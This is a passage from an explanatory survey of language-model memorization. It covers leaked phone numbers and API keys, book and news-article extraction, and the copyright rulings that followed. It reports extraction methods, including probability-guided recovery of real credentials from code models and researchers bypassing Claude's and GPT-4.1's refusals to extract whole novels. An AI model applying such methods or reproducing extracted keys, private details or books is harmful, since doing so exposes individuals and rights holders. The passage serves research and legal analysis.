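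The language of the text may also affect the risk. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical sentences in each of four languages. Given five words as a prompt, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 different pieces of its training text and the English one fewer than 1,000. The researchers attribute the gap to the structure of the languages, but each language had its own base model, which could explain some of the gap. They counted any matching text, not only personal details, so the figures don't show how many patients' details the models would reveal.

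### Consistent answers about public figures

Ha and colleagues report much higher rates for famous people. They asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for the birthday, email address and home address of 28 public figures, including actors, athletes, federal judges and the heads of technology companies. They used another model to write ten versions of the questions and instructed Llama not to search the internet. The reported leakage rates were 100% for birthdays, 58% for email addresses and 54% for home addresses.

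Ha and colleagues describe these results as "a precise birthday" and a "consistent" email and physical address, but an answer can be precise or consistent without being correct. A model can give the same wrong address ten times if it assigns that address a high probability. The researchers don't mention comparing the answers with the people's real details when they describe the measurement. The figures therefore show how often the model gives a precise or consistent answer, and an unknown share of those answers may be invented.

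Researchers could separate leaked details from invented ones with a few more checks. The simplest is to compare each answer with a reliable record. They could also ask the same questions about people who don't exist. If the model gives consistent addresses for them too, consistency is no sign of memorization. Finally, they could check how many of the email addresses a person could guess from the name and employer.

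Not every correct answer would be a leak, either. An actor's birthday is in encyclopedias, and no rule stops a chatbot from repeating it. But revealing a judge's home address could put the judge in danger. Ha and colleagues note a sharp rise in death threats against federal judges in 2025.

These results don't really conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, because the two studies tested very different people. Thousands of pages mention a famous actor's birthday, so a model can easily memorize it, while most people's phone numbers appear on a handful of pages at most. Neither study tested people in between, such as local politicians and doctors, whose details may appear on dozens of pages and whom strangers may have reason to look for.

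### Passwords and keys from code assistants

A random login key is far easier to trace than a phone number. A Google API key has four fixed characters followed by 35 that vary, which gives more than 10⁶² possibilities even if those 35 are only letters and digits. If ten billion keys were in use, an invented key would match one of them less than once in 10⁵² attempts. So when a model outputs a key that works, and the key was not in the prompt, the model almost certainly got it from a source. This reasoning doesn't apply to passwords that people choose themselves. If a model suggests "admin123", that password may well open somebody's account, but the model could have gotten it from anywhere.

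*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this property to compare real and invented keys. The researchers searched public code for six kinds of credentials and built 2,400 prompts from the files they found. Each prompt contained up to seven lines of the code preceding a key, followed by the key's fixed opening characters. StarCoder2, an open-weight code model with 15 billion parameters, then completed the key. The researchers blocked any token that would break the format, so every answer looked like a valid key.

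They then checked each key by trying to connect to the service. If that failed, they searched for the key on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and counted it as real if they found it there and it wasn't an example from a manual. For the comparison, they deliberately used equal numbers of real and invented keys, 311 of each, so the even split doesn't show how often the model leaks.

The model's token probabilities followed different patterns for real and invented keys. The first few tokens of a real key usually had fairly low probabilities, but by the tenth token, the probability was above 90% for all 100 real Google keys. This is probably because many keys start the same way, so the model has little information for predicting the next token until the first few characters identify one stored key. For invented keys, the probabilities remained scattered. Real keys also tended to come out several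 characters per token, while invented ones often came out one character at a time.

Nie and colleagues used these differences to build a method that favors tokens likely to belong to a real key. Across five code models and 1,200 test files, it recovered 1,076 real keys, compared with 845 for an ordinary search for the most probable continuations and 230 for an earlier extraction method. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it would not work on a service that returns only text.

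Some of the real keys in the experiment don't give access to anything valuable. A Stripe test key works only with simulated payments, and a Google OAuth client ID identifies an app but isn't a password. Other keys may still be on GitHub years after they stopped working. The count of real keys is therefore good evidence of memorization, but it overstates how many accounts an attacker could break into.

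According to Nie and colleagues, an earlier study of commercial code assistants got GitHub Copilot to produce 2,702 hard-coded credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer to produce 129. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, reports that at least two of the thousands of credentials still worked. The rest may have been invented, but they may also have been real keys that their owners had cancelled or that the researchers could not safely test. The two working keys prove that the tools can leak credentials, but not how often they do.

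Another study, also summarised by Nie and colleagues, found that about 8% of its prompts led Copilot to leak private information. Such rates depend heavily on the prompts. A researcher can prompt the model to supply a password by stopping right where one would come next, which programmers rarely do at work.

### Private numbers as business contacts

In 2026 several people learned from strangers that chatbots were giving out their phone numbers. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in *El País*, describes what happened to Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer. In August a woman sent him a WhatsApp message demanding a refund from an online pharmacy. When he explained that he was a private individual, she sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's.

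Fernando had received at least eight calls and messages by October. One person wanted a used mountain bike, and another asked about an order of mangoes. A woman's message described a gynecological treatment she was considering and showed him her name and photograph. When he could identify the chatbot that had given out his number, it was mostly Gemini Flash. The exception was ChatGPT, which had given it to a Russian cook looking for a restaurant job.

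The cause remains unknown, as Elia (2026) notes in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*. Fernando, who has had the number since 2021, suspects that it once belonged to a company. The experts whom *El País* consulted disagree. The AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may have appeared on business pages that the systems used. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggests that the models may have generated it without any such page, since they produce some combinations of digits more often than others. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), Google also called the number a possible hallucination, and an ordinary search for it returned nothing.

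The repetition rules out guessing in which every number is equally likely. If a chatbot drew a million numbers at random from a billion, the chance that a given person's number would come up even twice is about one in two million. Eight times would be practically impossible, even allowing for the news covering only the unluckiest people. Something made this number more likely than others, and that could be an old business listing or a tendency of the models. The ChatGPT case points slightly toward a listing, because two companies' models are more likely to have been trained on the same web page than to share an arbitrary bias toward the same nine digits. But this is only one case, and models trained on similar text may also develop similar tendencies.

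The failed search is weak evidence that no listing existed, because a page can remain in training data for years after it disappears from the web, and search engines don't index everything.

The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026), which reprints an article by Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review*, describes a similar case. In March a stranger contacted Daniel Abraham, an Israeli software engineer, for help with the payment app Paybox, because Gemini had given his number as Paybox's WhatsApp support line. Paybox has no WhatsApp support. Abraham searched for his number and found that someone had posted it on a local question-and-answer site in 2015, which may be where Gemini got it.

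The old post shows that Gemini could have trained on the number, but not that it did, or that the post caused the answer. When Abraham asked Gemini the same question, it gave him another stranger's number. When Guo asked, it gave the number of a credit card company that works with Paybox. We would expect the answers to vary like this if no single number is strongly associated with Paybox in the weights, but different search results could also explain the variation.

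Guo's article also describes a more direct case, in which a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private number. The number belonged to the right person, so Gemini is very unlikely to have produced it by luck. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab (2026), connects the article to research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

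Nobody knows how common such cases are. DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the web, told Guo that customer questions about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand. Some customers had asked a chatbot about themselves and received their real address or phone number, while others reported plausible but wrong details about someone else. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, and its count includes worries as well as confirmed leaks.

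Google and OpenAI could investigate the cause in ways that Fernando can't. They could first find the original conversations and check what was in the context window. If the chatbot had searched the web and one of the results contained his number, the search would explain the answer. If not, the company could search its training data for the number in all its usual formats. Finding it next to the name of a pharmacy or a bicycle shop would strongly suggest a source.

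If the number isn't in the data, or appears only in unrelated places, the company could turn off web search and compare the number's probability with that of similar Spanish mobile numbers after the same question. A high rank would confirm that the model favors the number. To find out whether a particular page was responsible, the company would have to train a smaller model with and without that page. Fernando can ask both companies to remove the number under European data protection law, but removing a source won't help if the model made the number up.

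### Amazon's warning

Companies have the same difficulty with their internal documents. In January 2023, *Business Insider* reported that a lawyer at Amazon had told employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT. The lawyer worried that OpenAI might train on what they typed, and had already seen ChatGPT answers that closely resembled existing material. People have often cited this as an early leak of company secrets.

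The dates make that unlikely. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, and the underlying model's training data mostly ended in 2021. Text that employees typed into it in December could hardly have been in the weights by January. The resemblance could have come from material that was already public, such as product documentation or interview questions that former applicants had posted. An employee might also have pasted part of the document into the prompt. Much internal writing is also predictable. Two competent engineers, for example, will often write nearly the same code for a routine problem.

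To show that the model leaked something, Amazon would have to compare the full conversation with the document and establish when the document was written and whether anyone outside the company had a copy. If an employee wrote the document after the training data ended and the prompt contained none of it, the model can't have memorized it, however close the match. If the document is older, Amazon could test whether the model predicts its text better than that of similar internal documents the model can't have seen.

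A company can also prepare by putting a different random string in each sensitive file. If a chatbot later produces one of these strings, the company knows which file got out, but not whether it got out through a chatbot, a public code site or a stolen laptop. Few outsiders can measure the risk more systematically. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that a model trained on several organisations' code may reproduce one organisation's code for another, and that no benchmark yet exists for this kind of leak on coding platforms.

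## Copyrighted books and news articles in model output

The source of a phone number in model output is often in doubt because the number is so short, but no model reproduces thousands of words of a novel or news article by luck. The disputes are about how much of a work someone can extract from a model and how often ordinary users receive copied text. The best evidence on the first question comes from experiments on books, and on the second from a lawsuit over news articles.

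### Fifty books in open-weight models

Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because researchers can calculate how likely a model is to produce each passage in a book. A. Feder Cooper and others did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study covered 50 books and 17 models and found that some of the models had memorized entire books nearly word for word.

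The results varied widely by model and by book. Even the largest models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely. Given a short piece of the opening, it generated all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, in one continuous run. Because the model continued from its own output, someone would need only the opening to extract the book this way. In the later census of four books, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens of real text before every passage, which requires having the whole book.

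The model continued to reproduce the text correctly after small differences. In an excerpt that Cooper reprints, the model's version and the reference copy differ on "Mum" and "Mom", possibly because the British and American editions differ, and the model's output then matches the reference again.

Fame probably explains much of why models reproduce more of some books than others. A bestseller enters the training data many times, in pirated files, quotations, study guides and fan sites, while an obscure novel may enter it once. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* compares how many ratings 81 books have on Goodreads, a website for readers, with how much of each book three models reproduced. The rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But ratings are only a rough guide to the number of copies in the training data. Several of the most memorized books, including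 *Harry Potter*, *The Hunger Games* and *Coraline*, are for children or teenagers, and their simpler prose may also make them easier to memorize.

The same study found that models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had memorized largely the same books, and even the same words in them. The book-by-book scores of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.90. Three companies with different designs and training methods are unlikely to get such similar results unless their training data overlapped heavily. An average over many books reveals little about any particular one, so an author who wants to know whether a model has stored a novel has to test that novel.

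### Four production models

Production models have refusals and filters that could keep a stored book from reaching users. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested these safeguards. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four models the first sentence or two of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

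They then compared the output with the real book, using a measure called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words of the book that appear in long, nearly exact blocks of the output ÷ total words in the book

Short matches don't count, so a model can't get a high score by producing many common phrases. The following results are for the first *Harry Potter* book, which has about 77,000 words.

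| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Approximate number of words | Did the researchers bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 74,000 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 59,000 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 54,000 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 3,000 | Yes |

GPT-4.1 reproduced text up to the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue, so its low score may reflect its safeguards more than how much of the book it had stored. Bypassing those safeguards took 5,179 attempts, compared with 258 for Claude.

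Extracting text from *Harry Potter* cost $2.44 with Gemini and $8.16 with Grok, while Claude cost between $55 and $135 per book, according to *Explaining regurgitation*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land (Rijo, 2026). The Gemini run cost less than most new paperbacks, while extraction with Claude cost more than buying the novel. The longest block of copied text in the study was 9,070 words, about 245 times the usual 37-word minimum for evidence of memorization.

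*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so they would probably have recovered even less of a novel picked at random. But Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of which were in copyright.

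The percentages also don't rank the companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model, reported single runs, and did not try to find the most that each model could output.

All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the results that September. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. In December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The figures for newer models could be higher or lower, because larger models tend to memorize more but better safeguards reduce how much of it appears in the output.

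The extraction rates that developers report would not show whether a model has stored a particular novel. One novel makes up such a tiny part of the training data that a model could store all of it and still have a very low rate.

### Fine-tuning that brings out other authors' books

Several developers let customers fine-tune their models, for example to write in a house style. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested whether fine-tuning can make a model reproduce books from its original training data. The researchers divided novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into the original text.

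The researchers tested the fine-tuned models by giving them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collecting 100 versions of each excerpt. A model that wrote long passages of a book word for word must have stored them during its earlier training.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books. Afterward, the longest passage copied by any of the three models was more than 460 words. Even models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other writers.

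The kind of text used for fine-tuning did matter. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's at extracting text from *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on simple machine-written stories brought out far fewer long passages. The researchers suggest that text like the original training data reactivates what the model learned from that data. If so, a company could fine-tune a writing assistant entirely on text it has the right to use and still get a model that copies other people's books.

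Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, is available both with and without chat training, which makes the effect of that training easier to see. The version without chat training reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. Chat training suppressed most of the copying, but fine-tuning on Murakami brought much of it back. This included text from two French novels, even though all the fine-tuning text was in English.

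Google's own filter corroborated these results. The fine-tuned Gemini model sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, and the notice named the book. This happened with *The Kite Runner*, *Sapiens* and *A Game of Thrones*, among others. Gemini's scores therefore understate what the model could have produced without the filter.

### The 85 to 90% figure

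The study became best known for reporting that the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books. This figure, called coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within at least one match of five or more consecutive words. The matches can come from any of the 100 versions of any excerpt.

Cooper, a co-author of both studies described above, published a critique of the paper in September 2026 after people involved in lawsuits asked about citing it. Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction and that fine-tuning can expose text memorized earlier. Two of Cooper's co-authors had previously fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. But Cooper rejects the coverage figure because a five-word match may be a common phrase and the summaries can supply the words.

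The counting method makes both problems worse. With 100 versions of every excerpt, the researchers searched about 100 times as much text as the book contained. A phrase that matched once counted everywhere it appeared in the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer copied more than 20 words in a row from the excerpt it was asked to write.

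Cooper also objected that the paper did not report how long the matches were. By November 2026 it included a breakdown:

| Longest match that includes the word | Fine-tuned on a different author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These percentages are shares of the covered words, not of the whole book. Average coverage in the first column was 48.5%, so 5.6% of that is less than 3% of a book. Most of the coverage therefore comes from matches that wouldn't count as memorization by the usual standard.

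For a few books, long matches alone cover much more of the text than they do on average. With GPT-4o, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. With Gemini, they covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*. For these books, the long matches are enough to support the claim that a model stores a large part of the text.

It is still unclear how many of the short matches come from memorization. The best test would be the matched comparison that Cooper proposed, with newer books as controls. The paper instead compares what the models wrote for one book with the text of an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11.1%, which shows how often common phrases match by accident, compared with 35.2% and 48.5% in the main experiments. But the summaries described a different book, so the comparison can't show how many matches occur because a summary gives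 the model the right names, events and wording.

The comparison also gives some support to another of Cooper's suspicions, that fine-tuning on real novels makes a model better at writing like a published book in general. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% coverage on the books whose summaries it received, while the fine-tuned models averaged more than that on books they hadn't been asked about. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on machine-written stories had a similar effect, raising its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, though the longest passage it copied stayed at 18 words.

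The summaries are a much less likely explanation for the long passages. With GPT-4o, about 40% of the copied passages longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarized, so the summary could hardly have supplied their wording. The researchers also found almost no relationship between how much a summary had in common with its excerpt and the length of the longest match.

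Even for a book with high coverage, the generated text would be a poor substitute for a bought copy. The matches are scattered through other text and may be out of order, so a person needs the book itself both to write the summaries and to put the matches together. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 for each of the 81 books. The more realistic danger is to someone who fine-tunes a model to imitate an author and unknowingly publishes that author's sentences.

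### News articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations

None of these experiments measures what ordinary users receive. The best figures on that come from the *New York Times* case, which a federal court in Manhattan has combined with similar lawsuits by other publishers and by authors. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and both sides' experts searched it for copies of the publishers' articles.

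OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, describes this search and three further tests:

| Test | Size | Result, as OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim copies, or 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen works | more than 68,000 answers | No copies |
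| OpenAI's expert tried to force copying of 19 randomly chosen works | more than 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of a work's text |
| The publishers' experts tried to force copying | more than 250 million prompts | Some text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The two sides roughly agree on how often copied text appears in the conversations. According to OpenAI, the expert for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group found a rate of 0.00011%, and the other publishers' experts found lower rates. The lowest, for *The Intercept*, was 0.000002%. That would be less than half a copy in 20 million conversations, so *The Intercept*'s expert must have counted differently or searched a larger set.

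The copies were also short. According to the brief, the longest that the experts identified were 29 and 43 words, and 29 words is below the usual minimum for evidence of memorization.

The search for books gave a similar result. In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) says that at most 0.00007% of conversations reproduced text from their books, equivalent to 14 in 20 million. The copied text was typically a few dozen words long.

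### Two rates for two questions

The 0.00012% and the 2.6% are so far apart mainly because they are shares of different things. The first is a share of all conversations, including those that never touch on a news story, and most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, homework or code. The figure is an estimate of how often copied articles reach users.

The second figure is an estimate of the share of the publishers' works from which a determined tester can get at least some text. It is better evidence of what the weights store. The experts had access to models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. A model could have a high rate on this test and a very low one in everyday use, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite an old article and the product is trained to refuse.

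Both percentages could represent large numbers of texts. Tobitt (2025) reports in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* that the 20 million conversations were less than 0.05% of those OpenAI had stored, so the full set contains more than 40 billion. At the same rate, it would include about 48,000 copies of the publishers' text. According to PPC Land, the *Times* alone has 6,030,928 articles at issue in its lawsuit. If the experts could get some text from 2.6% of a collection that size, that would be nearly 157,000 articles.

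An average of 4.4% is 44 words of a 1,000-word article, so the amount of text from each article would usually be small. But the average can be low even if a few articles come out almost whole, as happened with books.

The 2.6% may also understate how much the models stored of the articles they trained on. A model can't memorize articles it never trained on, but including them in the test lowers the percentage. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of them in the training data, according to PPC Land. If all the publishers' works had been tested with the same result, 2.6% of the total would be about 4.5% of those used in training.

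OpenAI's two smaller tests provide less evidence about the most exposed articles, because a random sample can easily miss them. If one article in 240 would have produced a copy, a random sample of 710 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The test of 19 works is too small to provide much evidence about millions of articles.

All these figures, including those for the publishers' tests, come from OpenAI's brief, and the publishers dispute the sample. In a July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of replacing millions of the conversations they had requested with others. They asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. If the missing conversations contained copied articles more often than the rest, the true rate is higher than 0.00012%. OpenAI repeated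 the count of 24 in an October filing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that, as of November, the judge had not yet ruled on whether the training was lawful.

The count also depends on OpenAI's safeguards. The lawsuits cover models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, including GPT-4o, which reproduced more than two-thirds of *Coraline* in long passages after fine-tuning. OpenAI says that, of these models, it trained only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books downloaded from LibGen. If so, GPT-4o must have learned *Coraline* from another source, such as another book collection or copies on the web.

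Older ChatGPT outputs could show how much the company's safeguards reduce copying. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before it introduced a filter against copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the rate of copying was much higher in those outputs than in later ones from the same models, the filter would be the most likely reason. If the rate was just as low before the filter, the main reason for the low rate would be that few people ask for old articles or that the models rarely recite them.

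## What copyright and data protection law say about leaks

When a chatbot reproduces a song or a private phone number, the output may infringe copyright or unlawfully disclose personal data. The model's weights may also be a legal problem if they contain a copy of the song or the number. Developers have more to fear from a ruling about the weights, because it would apply even if no user ever saw the text.

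Output can also infringe copyright when the model has not memorized the text it reproduces. CNN sued the search company Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 works. According to Rijo, the complaint describes Perplexity's browser assistant reproducing text from a paywalled article. An assistant can do that by copying from the page into its answer.

### When copied output infringes

Cooper and Grimmelmann write that regurgitation is copying in the legal sense, but that copying is not always infringement. The text may be out of copyright, licensed, or something nobody can own, such as an alphabetical list of US states. American law also allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copy and its effect on the market for the original. The same output might be fair use from a free, nonprofit service and infringement from a paid one.

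Copyright law sets no minimum number of tokens for infringement. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a court that found the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright. Another court held that a longer phrase, "most personal sort of deodorant", was not protected. A 50-token match is useful evidence of memorization, but it doesn't settle whether the output infringes copyright.

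### Is the model itself a copy?

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work in a stable form, from which someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, with a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann read this as a functional definition. A Blu-ray disc is a copy of a film even though nobody can see the film by looking at the disc, and so is a hard drive that holds the film at a lower resolution. They argue that a model is also a copy of a novel if someone can get the novel out of its weights.

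Developers, including Anthropic in court, argue that the weights hold statistical patterns and not texts. But a pattern can be as general as the usual length of a cat's whiskers or as specific as the word "regarded" following "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel. A model that learns enough of these specific patterns has stored the novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization depends on what text people can extract from the model, so it applies even if nobody can identify which weights hold that text.

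A model may produce a memorized passage only some of the time. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it still contains the passage, just as a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time still contains the record. They add that the probability of producing the passage must be high enough to rule out coincidence, since random typing could in theory produce any book.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, reach a narrower conclusion, predicting that courts will rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They would prefer a rule that ignored the weights and applied only to output. Cooper co-wrote both papers. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, used to represent the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including two discussed below.

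Lemley and Cooper start from two easy cases. Anyone can type *Hamlet* in Microsoft Word, but only by supplying every word of it, so it would be absurd to say Word contains the play. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, generates the first *Harry Potter* book from just a short excerpt, and does so every time with the same settings. They think a court would probably call that a copy.

The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 outputs can't all have been stored in the model, or it would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper suggest that if the model composes those outputs when prompted, it may be wrong to treat the one that matches a book differently.

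The best objection to this argument is that the memorized passage can be far more likely than any other output. If its probability is one in 1,000 and that of each other output is one in 100 million, it is 100,000 times as likely as any of them, which is hard to explain unless the weights hold something specific to it. The argument is therefore more convincing about the legal meaning of a stable copy than about what the model contains.

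Adi Haviv and others, whom Lemley and Cooper discuss, object to the idea of finding copies in weights. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the picture appears only after a separate system interprets the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that in extraction the language model generates the passage itself, without a separate system.

### A passage with a probability of one in a trillion

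Suppose a model would produce a certain 50-token passage from a novel once in a trillion attempts. Someone would need about 3 trillion attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take about 95 years at a thousand attempts per second.

Even so, the passage is probably not a coincidence. For closely matched books that the model had never seen, Lemley and Cooper report probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. One in a trillion (10⁻¹²) is 10,000 times the highest of these. Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument would make the model a copy of the passage if ruling out coincidence is enough. But they also write that retrieval has to work reliably enough, and one success in a trillion attempts would not meet that condition. Lemley and Cooper would find no copy if extraction really took that many attempts.

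Two passages that a model would each generate with a probability of one in a trillion may take very different amounts of effort to extract. If a passage has 50 tokens with a probability of about 57.5% each, greedy decoding would reproduce it on the first attempt. If 46 of the tokens are almost certain and the other four have a probability of 0.1% each, greedy decoding would depart from the passage at the first of those four. Under a test based on effort, a court could find a copy in the first case but not in the second.

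The probability that counts as evidence of memorization also depends on the kind of text. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a 50-token passage needed a probability above about one in 112,000 to count as memorized. A probability of one in a trillion would be no evidence of memorization there, though it is good evidence for a passage from a novel.

Under a test based on effort, a model's legal status can also change while its weights stay the same. If researchers develop a better extraction method next year, a court could find a copy in a model that it would have cleared today. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model contains a copy will depend on the model, the work and the state of extraction research.

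### What follows if the model is a copy

If a model is a copy, making it infringes copyright unless a defense applies, even if a filter keeps the text from every user. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that developers who share their weights could therefore owe more than companies that keep them private, although sharing does not make a model more harmful to authors. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and the *New York Times* has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's GPT models.

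Two defenses could still protect the developer. Courts ignore trivial copying, such as an artwork barely visible in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this rule to text that nobody can practically get out of a model, though no court has yet done so. The copy in the weights might also be fair use, particularly if its only effect is to help the model write new sentences.

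### Song lyrics in Munich

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court issued the first major ruling against a developer over the contents of its model's weights. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions.

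The court largely agreed. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and held that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models' weights or output, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). OpenAI also has to pay damages and disclose the revenue it earned from the reproductions.

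These facts would probably satisfy Lemley and Cooper's test too, since asking a simple question takes very little effort and doesn't supply the lyrics. The case therefore doesn't show how a German court would treat a text that takes thousands of attempts to extract.

The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Lemley and Cooper still describe the case as under appeal. The next decision will come from the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the lower court had already said a Hungarian case pending at the Court of Justice, C-250/25, would clarify how to interpret the EU rules.

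On July 31, 2026, GEMA won again in the same court, this time against the AI music company Suno. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de, describes an order that bars Suno from reproducing certain protected works or training on them without permission. That ruling isn't final either.

### Photographs in London

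A week before the first Munich decision, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and output, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an article that it had reason to believe was an "infringing copy".

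The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so a model could qualify in principle (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

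That finding is hard to reconcile with the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, which researchers got from Stable Diffusion by typing only her name. But a judge has to rule on the evidence in the case. Lemley and Cooper note that the two courts considered different models, media and evidence, so the London and Munich rulings may differ more on the facts than on the law. The London judgment does not settle what should happen to a model that does store a work.

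Tobitt (2025) reports that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 and called the possible effects on AI models and software far-reaching. Getty argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody has made an actual copy. If this argument succeeds, image owners might not have to prove memorization. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

### Fair use in the United States

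No American court has yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it, according to Lemley and Cooper. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes every work it was trained on simply because of that training. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that argument "nonsensical".

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled in separate cases, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that training language models on books was fair use. Neither case involved substantial copied output. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books. In *Kadrey*, Meta's Llama models produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them. The *Kadrey* judge also stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

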